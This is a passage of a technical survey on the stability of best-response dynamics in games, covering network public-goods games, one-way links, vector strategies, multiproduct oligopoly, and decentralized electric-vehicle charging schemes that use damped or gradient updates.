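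In the instability associated with $\lambda_{\max}$, all players deviate in the same direction and overshoot together, while in the one associated with $\lambda_{\min}$, neighbours deviate in opposite directions, and one does less because the other does more. In a network of two groups with links only between them, such as buyers and sellers, the two eigenvalues have the same absolute value, so taking turns does not widen the stable range. This applies to the pair and the circle of four.

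On the circle of four with $\delta = 0.6$, each player contributes 0.45 in the symmetric equilibrium. If players 1 and 3 start at 0.5 and players 2 and 4 start at 0.45 and move first, players 2 and 4 drop to 0.4 and players 1 and 3 rise to 0.52. Players 2 and 4 then drop to 0.38, and players 1 and 3 rise to 0.55. Play ends at $(1,0,1,0)$, where the potential is 1, compared with 0.91 at the symmetric equilibrium.

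More links can speed up convergence when players take turns, even when they make simultaneous play unstable. With $\delta = 0.4$, simultaneous play converges on the circle of four but diverges if all four players are linked. If players take turns, with opposite players moving one after the other, each round eventually multiplies deviations from equilibrium by 0.64 on the circle and by about 0.35 on average in the fully linked network. *Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks* (2026) studies how fast play converges when players move in random order. It notes that research on dynamics in networks had concentrated on strategic complements, particularly coordination games.

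### When a neighbour's effort fully replaces one's own

Yann Bramoullé and Rachel Kranton studied the case $\delta = 1$ in 2007. Each player wants her own contribution and her neighbours' contributions to add up to at least 1, and fills any gap herself. An equilibrium is specialised if every player contributes either 1 or nothing. In a specialised equilibrium, no two contributors are neighbours, and every player who contributes nothing has at least one neighbour who contributes.

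Bramoullé and Kranton found that few equilibria are stable under discrete-time best responses. *Stability in Games with Continua of Equilibria* (Bervoets and Faure, 2018) reports Bramoullé and Kranton's result that an isolated equilibrium is stable if and only if it is specialised and every free-rider has at least two contributing neighbours. A free-rider with two receives 2 and needs only 1, so she does not respond to a small drop in their contributions. If she has only one, she makes up for any drop herself, which gives the contributor a reason to cut back further.

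In a star network, one player in the centre is linked to three others who have no links among themselves. If the centre contributes 1 and the others nothing, each free-rider depends on the centre alone. If the centre drops to 0.99 and the others rise to 0.01, and all then best-respond simultaneously, the centre's contribution falls to 0.97, then 0.91, 0.73 and 0.19, staying at each level for one more period before the next drop. By the tenth period, the centre contributes nothing and the three others contribute 1 each. That equilibrium is stable because the centre has three contributing neighbours.

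Isolated equilibria are unusual when $\delta = 1$. With two linked players, every division $(\alpha, 1-\alpha)$ is an equilibrium, so no single equilibrium can attract play from all nearby points. Bervoets and Faure therefore examine the stability of whole connected sets of equilibria. They checked all networks with up to ten players and found a continuum of equilibria in at least two thirds of the four-player networks and at least 99.5 per cent of the ten-player networks.

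Their main theorem gives a stability test for the continuous-time process that can be checked by inspecting the network. A set of equilibria is stable if it contains specialised equilibria and, in each of these, every contributor forms a fully linked group with the free-riders who have no other contributing neighbour. The star with a contributing centre fails because its three free-riders are not linked to one another, while the pair passes. Every network has at least one stable set, since the specialised equilibria with the largest possible number of contributors always pass. About 68 per cent of the networks with ten players have exactly one.

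The same sets are stable when players move one at a time in random order, and when they move simultaneously with steps that shrink towards zero. But if players simultaneously take steps of a fixed size $s$, a set cannot be stable when $s$ is at least $2/p$, where $p$ is the size of its largest group in the check. In a triangle $p$ is 3, so steps must be smaller than two thirds. With steps of 0.8 and equal starting contributions, the three players end up alternating between contributing 0.125 and 0.625 each, so the total alternates between 0.375 and 1.875, while any equilibrium requires a total of 1.

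For other values of $\delta$, Bramoullé and two co-authors showed in 2014 that stability depends only on the links among active players, except in borderline cases where a free-rider is just about to contribute. An isolated equilibrium is stable in continuous time if and only if $\delta\,|\lambda_{\min}| < 1$ for the network of active players.

These predictions have some experimental support. *Public Goods Provision in Directed Networks* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2012 experiment by Rosenkranz and Weitzel in which specialised equilibria emerged more readily than other kinds.

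### One-way links

Influence often runs in only one direction, as when a city that cleans a river helps the cities downstream but not those upstream. *Best-response dynamics in directed network games* (Bayer, Kozics and Szőke, 2022) studies linear responses with a separate weight $w_{ij}$ for player $j$'s effect on player $i$, and shows that sequential best responses can then cycle.

In their first example, player 1 responds to player 3, player 2 to player 1, and player 3 to player 2, each with $1 - x$. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses one half. Play that starts at $(1,0,0)$ can go to $(1,0,1)$, $(0,0,1)$, $(0,1,1)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(1,1,0)$, and back to $(1,0,0)$. The second example has a host and a parasite. The host's best response is $1 + 2x_2$, because it has to make up for the parasite's damage. The parasite's best response is $1 - \tfrac12 x_1$. From $(1,0)$, the parasite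 rises to 0.5, the host rises to 2, the parasite drops to zero, and the host returns to 1.

Bayer and colleagues identify two classes of networks in which such cycles cannot occur. The first contains networks that become symmetric when players' strategies are measured in different units. This is possible exactly when the two weights of each link have the same sign, and the product of the weights around any loop is the same in both directions. For three players, the second condition is

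$$w_{12}\,w_{23}\,w_{31} = w_{13}\,w_{32}\,w_{21}.$$

These are also the only networks with a quadratic best-response potential. If players get regular turns and there are finitely many equilibria, play converges to one of them.

Networks in the second class have weak links. If the matrix of the weights' absolute values, excluding players' weights on themselves, has a spectral radius below 1, the equilibrium is unique. Play then converges to it in any order that keeps giving every player turns, even if players move only part of the way towards their best responses. This is the condition for dominance solvability from the section on simultaneous play. Here it applies to the whole game because responses are linear. In the first example the spectral radius is exactly 1, and the cycle disappears if all three weights are even slightly smaller.

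Networks without loops, such as the cities along a river, belong to this second class. The city at the source responds to nobody, the next city responds only to it, and so on downstream. Kukushkin had allowed a mixture of the two cases in 2005. In his games, players have ranks, and influence is reciprocal within each rank. Higher ranks may influence lower ones in any way, but lower ranks may not influence higher ones. Best responses cannot cycle in these games either.

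With public goods and $\delta = 1$, one-way links can remove the specialised equilibria, as they do in the loop of three players above. Huang and colleagues show that a specialised equilibrium exists exactly when the network has a kernel, a set of players who do not benefit from one another, while every other player benefits from at least one of them. A network without loops has exactly one such equilibrium, and a network without loops of odd length has at least one. Deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, so no known fast method works for every network. In large random networks, however, one exists almost surely.

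Making a one-way link mutual never destroys a specialised equilibrium and can create one. In the loop of three, for example, if player 1 also benefits from player 2, player 2 can contribute while the other two free-ride.

Huang and colleagues also prove that only specialised equilibria can be stable under best-response dynamics. This result depends on time being discrete. In the loop of three, the eigenvalues of the slope matrix are $-1$ and $\tfrac12 \pm 0.87i$, all with an absolute value of 1, so deviations do not shrink under the simultaneous process. But their real parts are below 1, so in continuous time each player's action returns to one half.

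*Asymmetric Network Games* (2025) uses α-potential functions for games whose links are nearly but not exactly mutual. When a player changes her strategy, the change in such a function differs from the change in her payoff by at most $\alpha$. Suppose that players move one at a time, and only if they gain at least $\alpha + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon > 0$. Every move then raises the function by at least $\varepsilon$, so if the function is bounded, play stops after finitely many moves. At that point, no player can gain $\alpha + \varepsilon$ or more by changing her strategy. More asymmetric links require a larger $\alpha$, which weakens this guarantee.

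## Strategies with several dimensions: what extends and what fails

So far each player has chosen a single number, but a strategy can also be a list of numbers, or vector, as when a firm sets prices for a dozen products or a member of a team divides her effort between several tasks. Most of the results about taking turns carry over if each player's rivals still affect her through only one number, but many fail if rivals affect her through several, even when payoffs are smooth and all players are identical.

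### Many tasks, one number

Jensen's best-response potential allows vector strategies as long as each player responds to a single number, and one of his applications is teamwork with several tasks. A simple case extends the earlier example of three engineers who each build one part of a machine. Suppose now that each engineer both designs and tests her part. The part works with probability $d_i t_i$, where $d_i$ measures the quality of the design and $t_i$ that of the testing, and each engineer earns 0.5 if all three parts work:

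$$u_i = \tfrac12\,(d_1 t_1)(d_2 t_2)(d_3 t_3) - \tfrac18\,(d_i^8 + t_i^8).$$

An engineer's colleagues affect her only through the probability that both of their parts work. Likewise, her effort on design and testing matters to them only through whether her part works. She minimises the cost of making it work with probability $x_i$ by setting both $d_i$ and $t_i$ to $\sqrt{x_i}$, which costs $\tfrac14 x_i^4$. This is the cost in the earlier example, so the two games have the same dynamics. If everybody starts with 0.5 on both tasks, simultaneous best responses raise both to 0.56, then 0.61, then 0.64, converging to the equilibrium at 0.71.

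The same reduction works whenever each player affects the others only through one number, her contribution, and the contributions add up to a total. For each contribution, the player uses the strategy that gives her the highest payoff at a given total, such as the cheapest way to produce a given output. This leaves an ordinary aggregative game in which players choose contributions. If the best contributions always rise or always fall with the rivals' total, the earlier results on turn-taking apply, even if the parts of a strategy move in different directions. For example, a workshop may make small batches by hand and large ones by machine, so it uses less manual labour when its output rises.

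Kukushkin's 2015 theorem covers vector strategies without this reduction. It requires that no coordinate of a player's best response fall when the number she responds to rises. This holds if a higher number makes each task more worthwhile and doing more of one task never makes another less worthwhile. The engineers satisfy both conditions, since better testing is worth more on a better design.

A fixed budget of hours causes difficulty because a player who has used it up cannot do more of everything. Kukushkin has a separate condition for this case, but it is restrictive. Roughly, a player's payoff can increase only along a fixed path, as when design and testing are useful only in fixed proportions.

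### Firms with many prices

*Multiproduct-Firm Oligopoly* (Nocke and Schutz, 2017) studies a market in which any number of firms set prices for any number of products. A firm's profit may have several peaks as a function of its own prices, so the standard existence theorems do not apply. Profits can also jump, which rules out Jensen's existence theorem. For example, a firm whose rivals have all withdrawn may earn more and more as its price rises without limit, but nothing if it withdraws its own product.

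In their model, product $j$ at price $p_j$ has an attractiveness $h_j(p_j)$, which falls as the price rises. Adding these up over all products, together with a constant $H_0$ for the option of buying nothing, gives

$$H = H_0 + \sum_j h_j(p_j).$$

Demand for product $j$ is $-h_j'(p_j)/H$. A firm's rivals therefore affect its profit only through their contributions to $H$, however many products they sell.

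Nocke and Schutz also show that one number determines all of a firm's own prices. Let $c_j$ be the marginal cost of product $j$, and let $\iota_j(p_j)$ be the price elasticity of demand for it if the firm ignored its own effect on $H$. In equilibrium, the firm sets its prices so that

$$\frac{p_j - c_j}{p_j}\,\iota_j(p_j) = \mu$$

for every product it sells. They call $\mu$ the firm's ι-markup. In the multinomial logit model, a standard model of how consumers choose between products, the rule means that the firm adds the same amount to the cost of every product. In another standard model, with a constant elasticity of substitution, it adds the same percentage.

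Selten's method then works with contributions. For each possible $H$, we calculate every firm's ι-markup and contribution, and we look for an $H$ that equals the sum of the contributions plus $H_0$. Nocke and Schutz prove that such an $H$ exists if every $\iota_j$ is non-decreasing in the price wherever $\iota_j$ is above 1. It is unique if the sum rises more slowly than $H$ at every solution, and they prove uniqueness for both standard models above.

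These equilibrium results also determine how best responses behave over time. Nocke and Schutz show that when $H$ is higher, a firm lowers all its prices, which raises its contribution. Contributions are therefore strategic complements. For complements, the condition that the sum rises more slowly than $H$ is also necessary and sufficient for local stability under the simultaneous process. If the equilibrium is unique and $H_0$ is positive, play converges to it from every starting point. Paths that start from the lowest and highest possible contributions approach it from below and above, and every other path stays between them.

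In the multinomial logit model, the test can be calculated from market shares. If a share $s_i$ of consumers chooses firm $i$, the slope of its best contribution is

$$b_i = \frac{s_i^2}{1 - s_i}.$$

The firm then adds $s_i^2/(1 - s_i + s_i^2)$ to the sum in the exact test, and this term is always less than the firm's share $s_i$. The shares add up to at most 1, so the sum is below 1. The equilibrium is therefore stable for any number of firms and products, even if all firms change their prices at once.

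Suppose two firms each sell a basic product that costs 1 and a luxury product that costs 2, with prices and costs measured in units of the logit parameter $\mu$. Suppose also that in equilibrium each firm attracts a third of consumers and the rest buy nothing. The equilibrium markup is then $1/(1 - \tfrac13) = 1.5$, so the prices are 2.5 and 3.5. If neither firm sells anything at first, each enters with a markup of 1.77, then lowers it to 1.54 and next to 1.51. Convergence is fast because the best-response slope at equilibrium is $\tfrac16$.

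### When the total is a list

Any game can be called aggregative, however, if players may respond to a sum of vectors with one coordinate per player. Suppose three players each choose a number, and write their strategies as $(x_1, 0, 0)$, $(0, x_2, 0)$ and $(0, 0, x_3)$. The sum is $(x_1, x_2, x_3)$, which lists every player's choice. A theorem about all games with vector aggregates would therefore have to hold for games in general.

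Kukushkin uses this device for his three-player game without an equilibrium, in which the players form a loop and each is active exactly when the next is idle. All players then respond to the same vector sum, and their best responses fall as it rises, but the game still has no equilibrium. Such a game is impossible with a scalar total, because no player could respond to one rival and ignore another.

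Novshek's method also requires that any two totals can be ranked, because it finds an equilibrium by lowering the total until the outputs match it. Vectors such as $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ cannot be ranked coordinate by coordinate, and Kukushkin writes that such partially ordered aggregates "seem hopeless". He is more optimistic about vectors that players compare by the first coordinate and then, if those tie, by the second, because any two of these can be ranked, but he notes that few results are established.

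Selten's method still reduces the size of the problem. With a hundred players and a total with two coordinates, for example, it leaves two equations in two unknowns. But the simple existence argument for one equation has no direct equivalent for two, and bisection no longer works.

In a 2005 paper, Jensen allowed vector aggregates but required each coordinate of the aggregate to depend on separate coordinates of the strategies. He proved that such a game with strategic substitutes has an equilibrium if it also meets some technical conditions. These conditions are essential, because Kukushkin's three-player game has the same separation into coordinates and falling responses but no equilibrium.

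When responses rise, Tarski's theorem still guarantees an equilibrium if the strategy sets have the right structure, but Kukushkin points out that best responses may cycle. Suppose that each player chooses 0 or 1, player 1 wants to copy player 2, player 2 wants to copy player 3, and player 3 wants to copy player 1. The equilibria are $(0,0,0)$ and $(1,1,1)$. Let play start at $(1,0,0)$ and let the players move in the order 3, 1, 2:

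| Player who moves | Strategies after the move |
|---|---|
| – | (1, 0, 0) |
| 3 | (1, 0, 1) |
| 1 | (0, 0, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 1) |
| 3 | (0, 1, 0) |
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) |

After six moves, play is back where it started. The cycle depends on who moves first. If player 1 had started, she would have copied player 2 and play would have stopped at $(0,0,0)$. At every point of the cycle two players want to move, and one of the two possible moves leads straight to an equilibrium. If chance picks the mover, play leaves the cycle after two moves on average. The game with falling responses has no equilibrium, so a random order of moves cannot bring play to rest there.

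### Identical players with several activities

These examples give each player her own coordinate. One might hope that vector aggregates cause less trouble if all players are alike and choose the same kinds of activities. Hefti provides a formula for testing this. At a symmetric equilibrium of $N$ players who each choose $k$ numbers, let $A$ be the $k \times k$ matrix that describes how a player's best response changes when one rival changes her strategy. It replaces the single slope $b$. The slope matrix of the whole game then consists of blocks, with zeros on the diagonal and $A$ everywhere else, and its spectral radius is

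$$(N-1)\,\rho(A),$$

where $\rho(A)$ is the spectral radius of $A$.

Let $v$ be a pattern of changes in a player's activities that $A$ multiplies by $\lambda$. If every player deviates by $v$, each faces $N-1$ rivals who do so and responds with $(N-1)\lambda v$. If one player deviates by $v$, another by $-v$ and the rest not at all, then for each of these two players the rivals' deviations add up to the opposite of her own, so she responds with $-\lambda$ times her own deviation. Every eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $A$ therefore gives the slope matrix the eigenvalues $(N-1)\lambda$ and $-\lambda$. With one activity, these are $(N-1)b$ and $-b$.

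Near a symmetric equilibrium, the game thus behaves like $k$ separate games with scalar strategies, whose slopes are the eigenvalues of $A$. If the eigenvalues are all real, the earlier limits apply to each. The equilibrium is then stable under the simultaneous process if they all lie between $-1/(N-1)$ and $1/(N-1)$, and under the sequential and continuous-time processes if they all lie between $-1$ and $1/(N-1)$. But the eigenvalues can also be complex, unlike the slope in a game with scalar strategies.

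Simple tests become less reliable too. With scalar strategies, the row sums and column sums of the slope matrix give the exact answer at a symmetric equilibrium, but Hefti notes that this is generally true only in one dimension. Suppose that there are two players and

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0.1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each player's first activity responds strongly to her rival's second activity, but her second activity hardly responds to her rival's first. The largest row sum and the largest column sum are both 2, so both tests fail. Yet the spectral radius is 0.45, and simultaneous play shrinks a deviation to a fifth of its size every two periods.

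### Uniqueness no longer implies stability

One direction of the earlier link between uniqueness and stability extends to strategies of any dimension. Under his assumptions on smoothness and boundaries, Hefti proves that if every equilibrium is locally stable under at least one of the standard processes, the game has only one equilibrium. A game with several equilibria therefore has at least one that is unstable under all of these processes.

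The other half was that with scalar strategies and strategic complements, a unique equilibrium is stable. Hefti's counterexample has two players and two activities, with

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

No entry is negative, so activities are complements near the equilibrium. The uniqueness condition requires the product of $1 - (N-1)\lambda$ over the eigenvalues of $A$ to be positive at every symmetric equilibrium. Here both eigenvalues are 3, and the product is $(1-3)(1-3) = 4$. As in Hefti's four-player example, two eigenvalues above 1 give two negative factors with a positive product, so the condition is met, but a small deviation can triple every period.

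The same thing happens if people play two independent copies of the earlier effort game, which had an unstable equilibrium at 0.5 between stable ones at 0.15 and 0.85. Each person now chooses two efforts, and there are nine equilibria. At $(0.5, 0.5)$, both eigenvalues of the combined response are 1.2, so this equilibrium is unstable but passes the uniqueness condition. We can still tell from the condition that the game has several equilibria, because it fails at $(0.5, 0.15)$, where the eigenvalues are 1.2 and 0.6.

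Hefti notes that uniqueness does imply stability if the game has complements everywhere and not only near the equilibrium, which limits what his counterexample proves. If an equilibrium with his matrix is the only one in a game with bounded strategies, some best responses must therefore decrease somewhere away from it.

Complex eigenvalues are a more serious problem. They come in pairs, $\lambda$ and its mirror image $\bar\lambda$, and each pair contributes

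$$\big(1 - (N-1)\lambda\big)\big(1 - (N-1)\bar\lambda\big) = \big|1 - (N-1)\lambda\big|^2$$

to the product. This is positive however large the eigenvalues are, unless they happen to be real. The uniqueness condition therefore cannot detect an instability in which play spirals outwards.

### A game that turns by ninety degrees

A smooth game with identical players can have this kind of instability. Let each player choose a point in the plane, $x_i = (v_i, w_i)$. Her payoff depends on her own point and on the vector total $X$:

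$$u_i = -\tfrac12 |x_i|^2 + x_i \cdot A X, \qquad A = \theta \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix $A$ turns a vector by ninety degrees and multiplies its length by $\theta$. A player's own part of the total drops out of her payoff, since turning $x_i$ by ninety degrees makes it perpendicular to $x_i$. Her best response is therefore $A X_{-i}$, or

$$v_i = -\theta\, W_{-i}, \qquad w_i = \theta\, V_{-i},$$

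where $V_{-i}$ and $W_{-i}$ are the rivals' totals for the two activities. The numbers can be read as deviations from a normal level. For example, firms may offer more discounts when their rivals advertise more, and advertise less when their rivals offer more discounts.

In the only equilibrium, every player chooses $(0,0)$. The eigenvalues of $A$ are $\pm i\theta$. Because their real parts are zero, the equilibrium is stable in continuous time for every $\theta$ and any number of players. Under the simultaneous process, it is stable only if $(N-1)\,\theta < 1$.

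If three players with $\theta = 0.6$ all start at $(1,0)$ and move simultaneously, each moves to $(0, 1.2)$, then $(-1.44, 0)$, then $(0, -1.73)$, then $(2.07, 0)$. After these four periods, they have made a full turn around the equilibrium and slightly more than doubled their distance from it.

To analyse turn-taking, treat each point in the plane as a complex number, so that turning by ninety degrees is multiplication by $i$. With three players, each new deviation is $a = i\theta$ times the sum of the previous two. The factors $\lambda$ by which a full round of three moves multiplies deviations solve

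$$\lambda^2 - (3a^2 + a^3)\,\lambda - a^3 = 0.$$

The larger solution has an absolute value of 0.76 when $\theta = 0.5$ and 1.08 when $\theta = 0.6$. At $\theta = 0.6$, the equilibrium is therefore unique and stable in continuous time, but both discrete processes diverge.

If all three players start at $(1,0)$ and take turns, their first six moves take them to $(0, 1.2)$, $(-0.72, 0.6)$, $(-1.08, -0.43)$, $(-0.10, -1.08)$, $(0.91, -0.71)$ and $(1.07, 0.48)$. Over ten rounds, their typical distance from equilibrium doubles.

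In a three-player game with scalar strategies and a slope of $-0.6$, the simultaneous process multiplies an equal deviation by all players by $-1.2$ each period, so it diverges at the same rate as above. But if the players take turns, each round eventually multiplies deviations by about 0.46, because the player who moves after an overshoot sees the new total and corrects for it. When responses turn by ninety degrees, the next player moves at right angles to the overshoot and does not undo it.

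The exact limit for turn-taking follows from the borderline case, in which a deviation turns with each move but keeps its length. With $N$ players it turns by $180/N$ degrees per move, and play converges if

$$\theta < \tan\!\left(\frac{90^\circ}{N}\right).$$

| Players | Stable θ, simultaneous | Stable θ, in turn | Stable negative slopes, scalar strategies, in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | below 1 | below 1 | above −1 |
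| 3 | below 0.5 | below 0.58 | above −1 |
| 4 | below 0.33 | below 0.41 | above −1 |
| 6 | below 0.2 | below 0.27 | above −1 |
| 10 | below 0.11 | below 0.16 | above −1 |

Taking turns removes the limit on the number of players for scalar substitutes, but here it raises the largest stable $\theta$ by less than 60 per cent, and that value still goes to zero as players are added.

The game has no best-response potential that could prevent this, because the influence between the two activities has opposite signs in the two directions, as between the host and the parasite in the previous section. When player A does more of her second activity, player B wants to do less of his first. But when B does less of his first activity, A wants to do less of her second. Identical players with scalar strategies influence one another equally in both directions, but with vector strategies the influence between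 different activities can be unequal even when the players are identical.

### Firms that produce several goods

The best-studied application is a Cournot market in which each firm produces several goods, the subject of Selten's 1970 book. Matsumoto and Szidarovszky credit Selten with the first model in which such firms choose quantities, and Wolfgang Eichhorn with the 1971 version in which they choose prices. *Dynamics of the Cournot oligopoly with multi-product firms* (Okuguchi and Szidarovszky, 1986) studies adjustment over time. *Dynamic oligopoly with complete information* (Szidarovszky and Okuguchi, 2019) compares four assumptions for linear markets: firms expect rivals to repeat their last outputs, correct their forecasts gradually, extrapolate recent changes, or move one after another. Matsumoto and Szidarovszky report that a 1994 paper by Szidarovszky and others gave necessary and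 sufficient conditions for stability in linear markets where firms adjust adaptively.

For best responses with identical firms, the conditions follow from the block formula. Let $X$ be the vector of total outputs, and let the vector of prices be $a - BX$. An entry of $B$ is the amount by which one more unit of one good lowers the price of another, or of the same good. Let marginal costs rise by $Dx_i$ when a firm produces $x_i$, where $D$ is a symmetric matrix. Firm $i$'s best response then changes with its rivals' total according to

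$$A = -\,(B + B^{\mathsf T} + D)^{-1} B,$$

where $B^{\mathsf T}$ is $B$ with its rows and columns exchanged. With one good, $B = 1$ and $D = d$, this is the earlier slope $-1/(2+d)$.

Suppose first that $B$ is symmetric, so that an extra unit of coffee lowers the price of tea as much as an extra unit of tea lowers the price of coffee. This holds when demand comes from one representative consumer with a quadratic utility function, as in Matsumoto and Szidarovszky's market. Suppose also that $B$ is positive definite, as it is when every good differs somewhat from the others. If marginal costs are constant, $A$ is $-\tfrac12$ times the identity matrix, however many goods there are and however closely they are related. Theocharis's result therefore still holds, and the simultaneous process converges only with two firms.

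With rising costs, let $\delta$ be the smallest eigenvalue of $B^{-1}D$, and suppose that no eigenvalue is negative. The simultaneous process then converges if

$$N < 3 + \delta.$$

The number $\delta$ is the ratio of the rate at which marginal costs rise to the rate at which prices fall, for the combination of goods least favourable to stability. For example, an extra unit of either of two goods might lower its own price by 1 and the other's by 0.5, while the marginal cost of each good rises by 1.2 per unit. Producing one more unit of both goods then lowers each price by 1.5, so $\delta = 1.2/1.5 = 0.8$. The dynamics therefore diverge with four firms that produce both goods, but converge with four firms in a market with only one good, where the limit is 4.2.

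Taking turns solves the problem completely if $B$ is symmetric. The game then has the potential

$$P(x) = \sum_i \Big[(a - c_i)\cdot x_i - x_i \cdot B x_i - \tfrac12\, x_i \cdot D_i x_i\Big] - \sum_{i<j} x_i \cdot B x_j.$$

The vector $c_i$ lists firm $i$'s marginal costs at zero output, and $D_i$ describes how they rise with output; both may differ between firms. When a firm changes its outputs, $P$ changes by exactly as much as that firm's profit. Since $P$ also has a single peak, sequential best responses converge from every starting point for any number of firms and goods. A vector aggregate therefore does not prevent convergence when influence between goods is mutual.

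Price effects need not be symmetric, though. Suppose that each firm sells a budget and a luxury version of a product. More luxury units in use may make the budget version more desirable, while more budget units make the luxury version less exclusive. Let the prices be

$$p_1 = a - X_1 + \kappa X_2, \qquad p_2 = a - \kappa X_1 - X_2,$$

where good 1 is the budget version, and let marginal costs be constant. The eigenvalues of $A$ are now $-\tfrac12(1 \pm i\kappa)$, so each response combines the usual reduction in output with a turn.

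In continuous time, the equilibrium is still stable for any number of firms, because the real parts are $-\tfrac12$. With two firms, both discrete processes converge if $\kappa$ is below 1.73. With three or more firms, the simultaneous process never converges from all nearby starting points, and turn-taking does so only if

$$\kappa < \tan\!\left(\frac{180^\circ}{N+1}\right).$$

The limit on $\kappa$ is 1 for three firms, 0.73 for four, 0.48 for six and 0.29 for ten. If $\kappa$ is 0.5, five firms that take turns reach the equilibrium but six do not. For any $\kappa$ above zero, turn-taking fails to converge once there are enough firms. Sequential best responses therefore depend on symmetric price effects to converge for any number of Cournot firms, and price effects are always symmetric in a market with a single good.

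## 2015 to 2026: adjustment rules that converge with vector aggregates

Taking turns no longer reliably prevents instability when a change in one activity makes rivals change another. Control engineers faced a similar problem when they wanted thousands of machines to settle on schedules, such as how much electricity to use in each hour of the night. Taking turns would have been slow with so many machines, and when all of them chose best responses at once, their plans oscillated. Because the engineers could program the machines, they could change the adjustment rule.

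### Cars that all choose the cheapest hour

Ma, Callaway and Hiskens, in *Decentralized Charging Control of Large Populations of Plug-in Electric Vehicles*, study electric cars that charge overnight. A car's strategy is a list of charging rates, one per hour, that add up to what its battery needs. The price in each hour rises with total demand. Other electricity use dips at night, and ideally charging would fill the dip and leave total demand flat.

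The cars plan in rounds before any charging starts. The utility broadcasts the average schedule, each car replies with its cheapest schedule at the resulting prices, and the utility broadcasts the new average. If an hour looks cheap, all the cars move into it and make it expensive, so they leave it in the next round. Ma and colleagues counter this by adding a penalty for deviating from the average schedule.

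Sergio Grammatico and three co-authors analyse a version of this model in *Decentralized Convergence to Nash Equilibria in Constrained Deterministic Mean Field Control*. If the average schedule is $z$, a car chooses its schedule $u$ to minimise

$$\delta\,|u - z|^2 + 2\,(a z + c)\cdot u.$$

Here $c$ stands for other demand, $a$ for how steeply prices rise and $\delta$ for the size of the penalty. Suppose that every car needs one unit of charge, spread over two hours with equal other demand. The amount it charges in the first hour is then

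$$u_1 = \tfrac12 + \Big(1 - \frac{a}{\delta}\Big)\Big(z_1 - \tfrac12\Big),$$

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. The slope is between $-1$ and 1 if $\delta$ is above $a/2$, and the plans then converge to an even split. With $\delta = a/4$, the slope is $-3$. If the first plan puts 0.51 of the charge in the first hour, the next three put 0.47, 0.59 and 0.23 there. After that, the whole fleet switches back and forth between the two hours.

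A large penalty stops the oscillation but also changes the game. Ma and colleagues find that the resulting equilibrium minimises generation costs if all cars are identical, and otherwise comes close to minimising them. In their simulations of a summer night in the American Midwest, plans settled within a few rounds when the penalty was in the range covered by the theorem. They also settled when it was slightly below that range, but not when it was far below.

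### Smaller steps and running averages

Grammatico and colleagues allow a small penalty and change how the coordinator updates the broadcast signal. The coordinator can replace the old signal with the new average reply or move it only part of the way there. Which updates converge depends on how the replies change the distance between two signals.

| Effect of the average reply on distances between signals | Update that converges | Penalty in the charging game |
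|---|---|---|
| Contractive: shrinks them by at least a fixed factor | full steps | $\delta > a/2$ |
| Nonexpansive: never increases them | any fixed partial step | $\delta \ge a/2$ |
| Strictly pseudocontractive: may increase them, but not once the reply is mixed with enough of the old signal | steps that shrink to zero but add up to infinity | $\delta > 0$ |

With a slope of $-3$, each round of replies triples the distance from equilibrium. If the coordinator instead moves the signal a fraction $s$ of the way toward the replies, each round multiplies the deviation by $1 - 4s$, so the plans converge if $s$ is below one half. Steps that shrink toward zero eventually fall below this limit, even if the coordinator does not know it. Their sum must be infinite because otherwise the signal might stop before it reaches an equilibrium.

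Steps of $1, \tfrac12, \tfrac13, \tfrac14$ and so on make the signal the running average of all past replies. In the example, the signal goes from 0.51 to 0.47, 0.53, 0.49 and then 0.50. It reaches the equilibrium exactly in four rounds only because of the numbers chosen.

Shrinking steps usually converge more slowly than full steps. When the update is a contraction, full steps reduce the error by at least a fixed factor per round, whereas the reduction guaranteed with shrinking steps tends to zero. A small fixed step can restore the faster rate under somewhat stronger assumptions. Grammatico, in *Exponentially convergent decentralized charging control for large populations of plug-in electric vehicles*, also obtains an exponential rate for large fleets of cars with different, strongly convex quadratic costs.

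These conditions do not depend on the cars' charging limits. With limits, a car's reply is the feasible schedule closest to the one it would choose without them. If the feasible schedules form a convex set, replacing two schedules with their closest feasible schedules never moves them further apart. The theorem assumes that all cars have the same quadratic cost function, although their limits may differ.

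*Robustness of Dynamics in Games* shows that when the reply map is a contraction, play ends up near its equilibrium even if players' actual replies are only close to those the map gives. If the replies are off by at most $\varepsilon$ each round and the contraction factor is $q$, the remaining distance to the equilibrium is at most $\varepsilon/(1-q)$.

Partial steps also work for the quarter-turn game with three players and $\theta = 0.6$, where both simultaneous and sequential best responses diverge. The leading eigenvalue, $1.2i$, becomes $1 - s + 1.2\,i\,s$ under the damped process, and its absolute value is below 1 if

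$$s < \frac{2}{1 + 1.2^2} \approx 0.82.$$

If all three players start at $(1,0)$ and move halfway to their best responses each period, they go to $(0.5, 0.6)$, $(-0.11, 0.6)$ and $(-0.42, 0.23)$. After four periods, their distance from the equilibrium is 0.37 times its initial value, whereas moving all the way to the best response each period would more than double it. Measured from the equilibrium, each best response is perpendicular to the current strategy, and the point halfway between them is closer to the equilibrium than either.

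With $N$ players, the limit on the step size is $2/(1 + (N-1)^2\theta^2)$. Partial steps therefore remove the instability for any number of players, but the steps have to become very small as that number grows. For ten players and $\theta = 0.6$, the limit is 0.07.

### Following marginal payoffs

A player can also change her strategy in proportion to her marginal payoff, without calculating a best response. Let $F(x)$ list every player's marginal payoffs with the sign reversed, one entry for each activity. A gradient step of size $\tau$ is then

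$$x^{t+1} = x^t - \tau F(x^t),$$

and a player whom this would take outside her limits moves to the nearest feasible strategy.

The key condition is that $F$ is strongly monotone, which means that there is a constant $\alpha > 0$ such that, for any two lists of strategies $x$ and $y$,

$$\big(F(x) - F(y)\big)\cdot(x - y) \ge \alpha\,|x - y|^2.$$

The condition means that if players move away from any point, the change in their marginal payoffs pushes them back overall. Some players may be pushed further away, as long as the total effect in the other direction is strong enough. The condition rules out a second equilibrium.

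Suppose that $F$ changes by at most $L$ times the distance between two points. The squared distance to the equilibrium is then multiplied by at most

$$1 - 2\tau\alpha + \tau^2 L^2$$

in each step. The middle term is the push back and the last is the possible overshoot. For a small step, the last term is much smaller than the middle one, so play converges if $\tau < 2\alpha/L^2$.

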